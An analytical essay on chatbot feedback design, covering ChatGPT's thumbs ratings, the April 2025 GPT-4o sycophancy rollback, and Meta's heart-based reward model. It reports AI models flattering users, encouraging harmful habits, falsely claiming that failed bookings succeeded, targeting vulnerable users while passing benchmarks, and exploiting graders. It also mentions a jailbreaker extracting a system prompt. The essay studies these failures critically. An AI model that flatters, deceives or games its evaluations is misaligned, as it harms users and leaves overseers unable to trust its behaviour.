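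Of the survey respondents who had given feedback, 95.1% found it easy. The survey didn't ask anyone else this question, so the figure is weak evidence about the obstacles others face. Among 78 people who had never given feedback, 27 hadn't known that they could, which is a failure of perception in Davis's sense. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied with ChatGPT and saw no need. The ratings leave out satisfied users like these 17, though the group is too small to support firm conclusions. Only one person chose the option of being dissatisfied and expecting no improvement from feedback.

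Of the 152 people who had written comments, only 17 (11.2%) reported any follow-up from OpenAI, and 15 of those were satisfied with it. Nearly half of the 152 neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had addressed their reasons for writing, perhaps because they had no way of knowing.

Cooper and Zafiroglu also looked for differences between kinds of users. They ran 40 chi-square tests, which compare the counts in a table with the counts one would expect if two answers were unrelated, and corrected the results for the number of tests. They measured the strength of each association with Cramér's V:

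$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the test statistic, $n$ the number of respondents, and $k$ the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. V is 0 if the two answers are unrelated and 1 if the association is as strong as it can be.

| Association | V | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and feedback after regenerating | 0.319 | Yes |
| Region and open text | 0.192 | Yes |
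| Thumbs and frequency of using ChatGPT | 0.166 | Yes |
| Earlier use of AI tools and open text | 0.154 | Yes |
| Earlier use of AI tools and thumbs | 0.037 | No |
| Work in AI and thumbs | 0.030 | No |

In Cooper and Zafiroglu's study, earlier use of AI tools was weakly associated with writing comments. Clicking a thumb had almost no association with earlier use, or with training or work in AI. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the feedback features appeal more to frequent users and to people who know about AI.

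Frequent users were somewhat more likely to have clicked a thumb, but the survey recorded only whether people had ever done so. Someone who opens ChatGPT daily has had many more chances to click than someone who opens it monthly, and would be more likely to have clicked at least once even if both rated the same fraction of answers. Frequent users supply more of the clicks because they use ChatGPT more, but the survey doesn't show whether they are also more likely to rate any given answer.

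The strongest of the 40 associations was between using the thumbs buttons and using the comparison shown after regenerating a response. People who had used one were more likely to have used the other, which fits the idea that some people habitually give feedback. If so, adding a second feedback feature may yield more data without many more people contributing.

### The six mechanisms, applied

The table below shows how Cooper and Zafiroglu apply the six verbs and the condition they attach to each. The last column, which gives the basis for each entry, is not theirs.

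| Mechanism | Affordance | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Feedback in the "helpful, honest, and harmless" format | Feedback goes from users to developers (dexterity) | Inspection |
| Demand | A conversation with ChatGPT before any feedback | Being a user (dexterity) | Inspection |
| Encourage | Thumbs; comparison after regenerating; written comments about performance | Ease of use (perception); frequency and familiarity (perception, dexterity); AI experience (legitimacy) | Survey for how common they are, interpretation for the encouragement |
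| Discourage | Feedback from groups; discussion among users | Feedback designed for individuals (legitimacy) | Inspection and interpretation |
| Refuse | Changing feedback later | Randomness of the model's outputs (dexterity) | Inspection for the refusal, interpretation for the reason |
| Allow | Feedback and discussion elsewhere, such as on social media | Existence of other channels (dexterity); features that suit some groups better (legitimacy) | Survey and interpretation |

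The demand is the hardest entry to dispute. Only users can click the thumbs, since there is nothing to rate until ChatGPT has answered something. A teacher who marks essays written with ChatGPT every week but never opens it has no button to click. The 2022 contest was also limited to registered users. OpenAI's current procedures are slightly more open. A shared conversation has a "Report" option, which apparently lets a reader complain about someone else's chat, but it is for reporting rule violations, not for rating answers.

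The request is also easy to verify, because the check boxes were in the window. The dexterity condition attached to it is odd, though, because feedback travels from users to developers as part of how the system works, not because some users have a skill that others lack. The entry is also out of date, since by 2024 a list of complaints had replaced the text box that appeared after a thumbs-down.

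The claim that the thumbs encourage feedback relies most on the survey, which may not be strong enough to support it. Many respondents had used the thumbs, but this could be because the feature is inviting or because it was the only one available. Telling these apart requires a second design for comparison. The ease that respondents reported is better evidence, because Davis defines encouragement in terms of making an action easy and appealing.

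The comparison after regenerating seems to be wrongly classed as encouragement, which is a response to something the user already wants to do. A person who clicks "regenerate" wants another answer, not to compare two. ChatGPT's interface displayed the question of which answer was better, and the user could ignore it, which makes it a request. Such a question can also collect ratings from people who would have had no impulse to click a thumb. It still reaches only those who regenerate, and they have presumably often just read an answer that disappointed them.

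The claim that ChatGPT discourages group feedback rests on the absence of any feature for it. One person rates one answer in a private chat, and the feedback window has no place to see or discuss what others think. Inspecting the interface is enough to establish this, but it is less clear that "discourages" is the right verb. If a group has no way at all to submit a joint opinion, the interface "refuses" group feedback. If five colleagues can gather around one screen and agree on a thumb, "discourages" is fair. The survey topics that Cooper and Zafiroglu list do not include whether respondents had ever wanted to give feedback as a group, so the number of people affected is unknown.

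The last entry, allowing, is supported by solid numbers. About a fifth of the respondents (103 people) had shared feedback on ChatGPT elsewhere. Of these, 42 had used X (formerly Twitter), 18 Facebook, 17 Reddit and 17 Discord, and ten had contacted OpenAI directly. But ChatGPT's interface could hardly have stopped people from posting feedback on other sites, so the entry describes the product's surroundings more than the product itself. Cooper and Zafiroglu add that it is unclear whether OpenAI uses such discussions in development.

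### Why users couldn't change a rating

Users can't change their feedback after submitting it, even if they learn something new or change their minds, according to Cooper and Zafiroglu. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the "stochastic nature of the system". A language model picks its words partly at random, so a user who enters the same prompt again will probably get a different answer and can't rate the original one again.

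This argument confuses getting the same answer again, which randomness makes difficult, with changing the rating of an answer still on the screen, which randomness doesn't affect. The company has stored the answer and the click, so it could let the user replace a thumbs-up with a thumbs-down, much as social media sites let people withdraw a "like".

Users' complaints point to a missing control for correcting ratings. In a reply to *Feature Request*, a ChatGPT user describes hitting the wrong thumb for about the fifth time and rating an excellent response as bad. The user immediately tried to close the window but found no way to change the rating, although the response was still there. Another user, in *User Feedback for OpenAI*, complains that tapping a thumb produced no clear highlight, which made it hard to tell whether the tap had registered or which thumb it had hit. Design also affects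 whether users can reach older answers. According to *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, a 2026 post, earlier versions of edited messages still appeared in search after an update, but the arrows for reaching them were gone.

"Refuse" was therefore a reasonable verb for the interface these users describe, but the condition beside it should be the lack of an undo button. The correction matters because a company can add an undo button much more easily than it can make a language model produce the same response twice. Outsiders can't easily establish whether every version of ChatGPT has lacked one.

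How much harm does the missing button do? That depends on why people want to change their ratings. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all clicks land on the wrong thumb, whatever the answer. An answer whose true share of thumbs-up is $p$ will then show a share of

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If 5% of clicks are mistakes, an answer that should get 70% thumbs-up gets 68%, and one that should get 44% gets about 45%. The gap between them shrinks a little, but their order stays the same as long as fewer than half of the clicks are wrong. The "bad data" from mistaken taps that worried the forum user is probably the lesser problem.

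Changes of mind are worse because they are not random. A user gives a thumbs-up to code that looks right and discovers the next day that it loses data. Another gives a thumbs-up to a confident summary, then finds errors in it after reading the original document. Most such corrections would change a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, and they would be concentrated on answers that look better than they are. If users can't make them, those answers keep an undeserved advantage over plainer, more reliable ones. Like the uneven clicking in the spreadsheet example, this error varies with the answer, so it can change the ranking. No one has published a measurement of it for ChatGPT, and an undo button would help only to the extent that people came back to use it.

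### Whether the design keeps users to performance

The claim that the interface encourages comments about performance also deserves a test. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 people who had written comments why they wrote their most recent one. They gave one point to each motivation a respondent selected and two more to the main one.

| Motivation | Points |
|---|---|
| Contributing to AI development | 159 |
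| Commenting on a specific use | 94 |
| Reporting a technical issue or bug | 74 |
| Suggesting features or improvements | 73 |
| Expressing social or ethical concerns | 32 |
| Other | 15 |

Social and ethical concerns received about 7% of the points. Cooper and Zafiroglu write that the focus on performance "appears to be shaped by the affordances of the feedback system itself". They don't think the interface explicitly discourages other topics, since the text box accepts any comment.

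The pattern holds in this sample, but the top category makes it less clear, because someone who wrote to OpenAI about racial bias could well have ticked "contribute to AI development". When answering a second, open question about which feedback was most useful for improving ChatGPT's "performance or impact", respondents again focused on bugs, wrong information, speed and quality, though the word "performance" would tend to prompt such answers.

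The claim that the interface shaped what respondents wrote about is much weaker, because they had all used roughly the same one. Their uses and backgrounds could also explain what they wrote about. Most used ChatGPT to answer questions, draft text or help with academic research, where the usual problem is a wrong answer, and many came from forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts. The check boxes also count against the claim. Their "helpful, honest, and harmless" framework shows users harm as one of three headings, yet few respondents gave social or ethical concerns as their reason for writing.

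There is still a good argument that the design affected what feedback users gave. The text box opened when a user rated a particular answer, so someone annoyed by an invented citation had an obvious place to say so. A user who thought that ChatGPT was making students lazy, or that it described nurses as women across thousands of conversations, had no single answer to attach the complaint to. They could still write it in the box, but nothing about the box suggested doing so. This argument is based only on the interface, and the survey neither strengthens nor weakens it.

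OpenAI could settle the matter by randomly showing some users the ordinary window and others a window with a question about whether the answer might harm anyone, then counting the topics in the replies. Outsiders could run a similar experiment with a mock-up. OpenAI may already have the data for a rougher comparison, since the entries to the 2022 contest and the comments from the ordinary text box date from the same weeks. The contest attracted people who wanted its prize, so a difference between the two wouldn't be due to the form alone. If even the contest entries were mostly about bugs, however, the text box would not be the reason users write about bugs.

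Cooper and Zafiroglu describe ChatGPT's feedback features as narrowing from free-text forms to text windows to single buttons. They argue that OpenAI wanted varied and substantial reports of harm but settled for data that fitted its existing training process. In their view, this keeps users in the role of consumers, and companies should instead hold a continuing dialogue with the public about what the models are for. The narrowing was less steady than they suggest. OpenAI's launch post mentions both feedback through the interface and the contest form, and the contest was always due to end on 31 December. The interface has since gained a labelled option for reporting safety and legal concerns. They are right, though, that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone can't provide the feedback OpenAI asked users for in 2022. It records approval or disapproval together with the conversation, so somebody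 at the company would have to read the conversation to discover a novel risk.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback about the content filter is hard to interpret when the question is unclear. OpenAI had asked for reports of both harmful content that the filter missed and harmless content that it flagged. In *I’m confused about the thumbs up/down in regards to the following message*, a user who had received a usage policy warning couldn't tell whether a thumbs-down meant that the content violated the policy or that it didn't. Another user had been just as confused and had asked ChatGPT to explain. If people click the same icon to mean opposite things, OpenAI can't use the number of clicks to identify the filter's mistakes.

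The newer route for reporting harm avoids that ambiguity because the user selects "Safety or Legal concern". But it starts with a thumbs-down, so it works best for harm that the user noticed and disliked. If ChatGPT warmly encourages a user's reckless plan, the user may be delighted with the answer. They would then have no reason to report it, and may well click thumbs-up.

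## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with a new version whose training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rollout finished on Friday, and on Monday OpenAI started to undo it because the new version flattered people. OpenAI said the ratings had likely contributed to the problem. This is the best-known case of one-click ratings helping to make a chat model worse, although how much they contributed is far less certain.

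### From rollout to rollback

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) and fresher data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints began right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said the model's behaviour went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

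Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. That version, from late March, was called "GG" inside OpenAI, and the April version was called "HH". Altman wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG anyway because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

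### How small changes can add up

OpenAI trains on a weighted mixture of reward signals. It says the April changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the new signals came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI hasn't described the primary signal.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can write a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal the remaining $1-w$, the candid answer leads by

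$$0.3\,(1-w) - 0.5\,w = 0.3 - 0.8\,w$$

The candid answer scores higher as long as $w$ is below 0.375. Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.2 cuts its lead from 0.3 to 0.14 but leaves it ahead. A second change that favours flattery by 0.15 would also leave the candid answer ahead on its own, but the two changes together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.01. This would fit OpenAI's observation that each change had looked beneficial individually, although OpenAI doesn't explain how memory or fresher data would weaken a reward signal.

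A narrow lead in reward can produce a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the size of the effect for the usual objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best possible policy under that objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. If $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the agreeing and the correcting answers, their result can be rearranged as

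$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one and $\beta$ is 0.25, the last fraction is $e^2$, about 7.4. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 65% of the time afterwards. A model that agreed once in a thousand answers would still agree less than 1% of the time, because this kind of training amplifies a tendency the model already has.

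To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

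They also conjecture that rewards encourage more sycophancy when people judge answers to their own prompts, since a rater who shares a misconception in the prompt will tend to favour agreement. ChatGPT's users usually do this when they click a thumb, but nobody has tested the conjecture on those ratings.

### Why the A/B test favoured the wrong version

Before launch, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, carried out safety checks aimed mostly at malicious users, had staff test the model by hand, and ran a small A/B test. None of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it.

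The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out among the handful of candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

This test was a poor check on training, and a larger one would have had the same flaw. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them in a trial, whether by helping people or by flattering them.

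The side-by-side votes avoid the uneven clicking of the spreadsheet example. The employees' description suggests that HH won those votes as well. If it did, people preferred its answers when they saw them, which would make the incident decent evidence that users reward flattery but poor evidence that uneven clicking misled the reward model.

OpenAI says that expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, that some thought it felt "slightly off", and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may describe different stages of the review, but they are hard to reconcile fully. In both, OpenAI put good metrics ahead of the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the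 wrong call".

### What a thumb can't record

The thumbs buttons sit directly below the answer, so they are easiest to click just after reading it. In Davis's terms, the design encourages a quick verdict on a single answer and discourages one a week later. Flattery gets good ratings under those conditions because it pleases immediately and any harm comes later, perhaps when the business it praised has failed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's post of 29 April, similarly says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

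A user who reads that their idea is brilliant can't tell from that one answer whether other users get the same praise. Indiscriminate praise is visible only across many answers or many users, but each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to only one answer.

Some experimental evidence supports waiting before asking for feedback. *RLHS* (2025) tested feedback given after evaluators saw simulated consequences of a model's advice. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, models trained on this feedback served users' interests better than models trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. However, the simulated consequences were available at once, and real ones may take weeks to appear.

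The A/B test results suggest that the timing of ratings was not the only problem. HH also did well on daily return visits, a slower measure than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A person who enjoys flattery one day may well return for more the next without ever regretting it. A later rating helps only if the user has learned something in the meantime, such as that the advice was bad.

### Other possible causes

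Many accounts of the incident state its cause more confidently than OpenAI does. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says OpenAI gave more weight to user satisfaction, so the system learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams at OpenAI traced the problem to HH's training, which had put too much weight on conversations that users liked. OpenAI's own post calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that the changes may have "played a part" in combination. OpenAI could test the explanation by retraining HH without the thumbs signal and measuring how sycophantic it is, but if it has done this, it hasn't published the result.

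At least part of GPT-4o's flattery apparently came before the new thumbs reward. OpenAI says the April update introduced that reward, but the March version, GG, was also sycophantic. Thumbs may have influenced GG in some other way, for instance by helping it win its own A/B test.

The system prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it before and after the rollback. The earlier version reportedly included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI says that changing the prompt on Sunday night quickly mitigated much of the harm. This doesn't establish whether the prompt caused the harm, because an instruction not to flatter can also suppress flattery learned in training.

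Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) have since measured a similar effect in 14 models, using invented users' messages that called for correction or at least some resistance. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Long analytical text unrelated to the user lowered the rate slightly, so the extra length wasn't responsible.

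Another possibility is that agreeable answers win under any interface that asks users for their judgment straight away. The same researchers, most of them at Meta, examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. For each dataset, they computed how often people chose the more validating answer minus how often they chose the less validating one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
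|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the requests | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

None of these people clicked a thumb, so a preference for validation doesn't depend on thumbs. The preference isn't universal either. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and validation was often preferred where the user was right and deserved it. The last column shows that when users made bad moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena leaned heavily towards the answer that went along with them, while the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the choice of annotators may explain part of this difference. The prompts and models also differed, so the comparison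 can't isolate the effect of the interface. Still, Chatbot Arena probably resembles ChatGPT's side-by-side votes most closely, and its result makes it less surprising that those votes didn't reveal a problem.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether preference data is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. They conclude that developers' choices of training data deserve more of the blame and users' preferences less.

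That is a good explanation of why GG might have been sycophantic, but it explains less about HH. The open models learned from curated preference datasets, not from users' ratings of answers to their own questions, and both versions of the model that OpenAI compared had been through the earlier stages. Most likely, the thumbs reward, along with memory and perhaps the prompt, strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had. No public evidence shows how much the thumbs reward contributed.

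### Training on simulated thumbs

Researchers can isolate the effect of thumbs feedback in a simulation, but not in the GPT-4o incident. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on simulated thumbs alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. Conversations in the top sixteenth counted as thumbs-up, those in the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and the rest as unrated. The researchers trained the model on these labels with KTO, let the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

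The conversations were of four kinds: therapy-style chats in which users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, requests to book a ticket or a table with a tool that always failed, advice about a risky action, and questions about politics. Within a few cycles, the model was encouraging drug use and theft in the therapy-style chats. In the booking chats, it told users that their bookings had gone through. This earned good ratings because users couldn't see the error and gave their rating before they could discover that they had no booking.

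In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers thought this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so they made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

The model could learn to answer gameable users differently from the other 98% because each prompt included notes on the user's background, and the notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Feedback from the majority therefore didn't override what the model learned from the rest. Subtler clues also worked. In a follow-up in which half the users were gameable, a difference in favourite colour was enough. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, and the model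 had to tell them apart over two turns. It ended up behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The way the simulation assigned thumbs may also have increased the minority's influence. If the researchers pooled all conversations and gave a thumbs-up to the top 6.25%, as their published algorithm suggests, a group making up 2% of users could supply almost a third of the positive examples, provided its members were the most enthusiastic raters. Real users also rarely click the thumbs, so a small group that clicks often could have a similarly outsized influence.

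GPT-4o's flattery was so widespread that users noticed within hours. Behaviour that targets a small group of users would be much harder to catch. If only 2% of users get different answers, the overall approval rate can't move by more than 2 percentage points, even if all of them switch from thumbs-down to thumbs-up. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal targeted behaviour in an experiment where 2% of users could be manipulated into giving positive feedback, because the trained model scored the same as the original.

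Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. That is arguably worse than doing nothing, because better scores can hide the harm. Using a second model to veto harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking chats the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of making a booking.

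The experiments involved no real users. The researchers concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works, and they argue only that the behaviour can emerge, not that it is common. Two other differences from ChatGPT seem important. Thumbs went reliably to the most and least satisfying conversations, with no misclicks and no satisfied users who left without rating. User approval was also the only reward, whereas OpenAI mixed it with signals for correctness and safety. The results held for three models of different sizes from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so they aren't specific to one model.

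The share of real users who are gameable is unknown. The closest public figure is OpenAI's estimate, made after it released GPT-5 in August 2025, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. That is about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, but far below the 2% in the simulation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. Nobody has shown that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused any of these crises.

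### What OpenAI changed

In its post of 29 April, OpenAI said it was revising how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In its post of 2 May, it promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

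OpenAI's later statements give little detail about how it now uses feedback. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness, but it did not describe the change. The same post says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits were one of the measures that had favoured HH.

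To counter sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for it and used the score as a reward signal, according to the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

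Shapira and colleagues proposed a similar remedy in theory. They show that subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief can stop training from increasing sycophancy, and they derive the smallest penalty that does so. They also warn that any detector of agreement will make mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit. OpenAI hasn't said whether the same grader produced both the reward and the reported improvement. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model exploiting the grader's mistakes, as the booking model learned to get past the veto.

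User preferences still directly influenced GPT-5. OpenAI continuously trained its router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer, on signals that included how often users preferred each response. Users were less fond of the new model, and some called it colder and said they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

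## Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta has published the weight it gave a reward for users' heart reactions and a comparison with a model trained without that reward. OpenAI has published neither for the thumbs reward it used in GPT-4o. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, then tested all three on real users of the Meta AI chatbot. Versions with a higher weight received more hearts and said goodbye more often.

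### A gesture borrowed from messaging

Users of Meta AI can press and hold one of the chatbot's messages and then pick a heart as a reaction. About one message in a thousand gets a heart.

ChatGPT's thumbs are visible under the answer. A long press usually has no visible cue, so the heart is a hidden affordance for anyone who doesn't already know the gesture. People who message their friends on Meta's apps probably do know it. Meta added press-and-hold reactions to Messenger in 2017, and Moxon (2017) presented them in *Introducing Message Reactions and Mentions For Messenger* as a "lightweight way" to acknowledge a message or show a feeling. According to Instagram's help page, users also press and hold a message from Meta AI to reply to it. Nothing about the gesture suggests that a heart grades an answer or could train a model. In Jenny Davis's terms, users may perceive the option without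 perceiving it as a rating.

The gesture also takes more dexterity than tapping an icon, which makes it harder for somebody with a tremor. Han and colleagues don't report who gave hearts, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much this matters. The design probably discourages users who only want to mark a recipe as correct, but it gives those who want to return a friendly word a familiar way to do it.

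Hearts clustered in what the researchers call AI bonding, in recommendations and in personal writing. Among the messages that received hearts, they found encouragement, factual answers that users apparently took to be correct, and messages that seemed to end the conversation happily. Users often gave a heart as a friendly way to close the chat.

People also use hearts to close exchanges with each other. *Reacted to Your Message* (Magno, 2023) examines six of Magno's own Messenger conversations with friends in the Philippines. In one, a friend promised to ask her mother about something and report back, and Magno's heart both acknowledged the promise and closed the conversation. *The Use of iMessage Tapbacks as Sequence-Closing Seconds* (Rudin, 2025) describes a similar use in iPhone group chats, where a heart on an offer to bake cookies expressed thanks and called for no reply. Both samples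 are tiny and come from the researchers' own circles, but the findings fit what Meta saw in its chatbot data.

### A million examples, mostly without hearts

Han and colleagues built a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the chance that a message would get a heart. They started from Llama 3 8B and trained it with binary cross-entropy on a million examples. Each example contained an answer, the user's prompt and up to ten earlier conversation turns. A tenth of the answers had hearts, and the researchers labelled the other 900,000 as 0. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting 100,000 hearts takes roughly 100 million messages.

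Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% is called upsampling. By itself, it is fairly harmless. Like a constant ratio between the two rating propensities, it multiplies every message's odds by the same number, in this case 111, which changes the scores but not their order. A message with a 0.1% chance of a heart gets a score of 10%, and one with a 0.2% chance gets 18%. An engineer can recover the true probabilities by dividing the odds by 111.

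Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, derive this shift and warn about models that are too simple for the data. In their invented example, oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. A model with a single effect for oatmeal estimates that it raises risk in the full population but lowers risk in a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. An 8-billion-parameter language model is much more flexible, so upsampling probably didn't cause such a stark reversal in P[Love].

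Labelling silence as 0 changes what the model learns, and no division afterwards can undo it. Researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, where some examples are known to be good and the rest could be either good or bad. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, the computer scientists Jessa Bekker and Jesse Davis (2018) describe the assumption that all the unlabelled examples are negative as the simplest and "most naive" one. They also explain that a model trained this way still ranks examples correctly if the labelled examples are a random sample of all the good ones. The ranking is also correct if the labelling favours the clearest cases, so that the answers more likely to satisfy people are also the ones that satisfied people are more likely to mark.

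Neither condition seems to hold for hearts. Users are more likely to heart a pep talk than a spreadsheet formula, however good the formula is. The reward model therefore learns users' satisfaction multiplied by their readiness to click, as in the earlier spreadsheet example, and their readiness to click a heart depends heavily on tone.

If Meta only wants to predict hearts, a message without a heart is correctly labelled 0. But that label is misleading if the prediction is treated as a measure of satisfaction. Han and colleagues say that hearts are a proxy and that they don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. Yet in their general definition of the label, 0 means negative feedback, while nearly all the 0s in their dataset came from users who had given no feedback.

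This labelling sometimes leads P[Love] to give low scores to valid refusals, because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just declined a request, even when it was right to decline. The researchers tried removing such examples with a simple safety classifier, but this barely helped. They then left the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the low scores.

### Why Meta chose hearts over thumbs

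Meta AI also collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To choose between the signals, Han and colleagues compared each user's ratings on their first day with whether the user was still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for first-day activity such as the number of prompts.

| First-day signal | Odds ratio for returning, per 10-point rise |
|---|---|
| Share of messages with a heart | 1.08 |
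| Share with a thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Share with a thumbs-down | 0.93 |

An odds ratio of 1.08 means the odds of a new user returning were 8% higher, for example a return rate of about 52% instead of 50%. All three results were statistically significant, but the study gives no margins of error, so it's unclear whether hearts predict retention better than thumbs-up. Thumbs-down was related to retention about as strongly as hearts, but in the opposite direction.

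Ten percentage points is a very large difference for a reaction that appears on 0.1% of messages. A new user who receives ten answers and gives one a heart is ten points above a user who gives none, so the comparison mostly separates people who use hearts from people who don't. Someone who likes a chatbot on the first day may both send it hearts and come back. In that case, training a model to get more hearts won't necessarily bring anyone back.

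Hearts were also plentiful in absolute terms and, in the researchers' view, unambiguous. They admit that choosing a signal "often begins with 'vibes'".

P[Love] predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. The researchers also used P[Love] to score answers from ten earlier chat models, none of them trained on hearts, to the same 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in live A/B tests. This is an impressive result for choosing between models, but it rests on only ten data points, and a score can become a less accurate predictor once a company trains models to raise it.

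The messages behind the 85% figure came from different conversations, so a reward model could do well by recognising the kind of chat that attracts hearts, even if it couldn't tell which of two answers to the same prompt was better. In a small experiment on this problem, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers from Anthropic, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these single answers ranked new pairs only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs.

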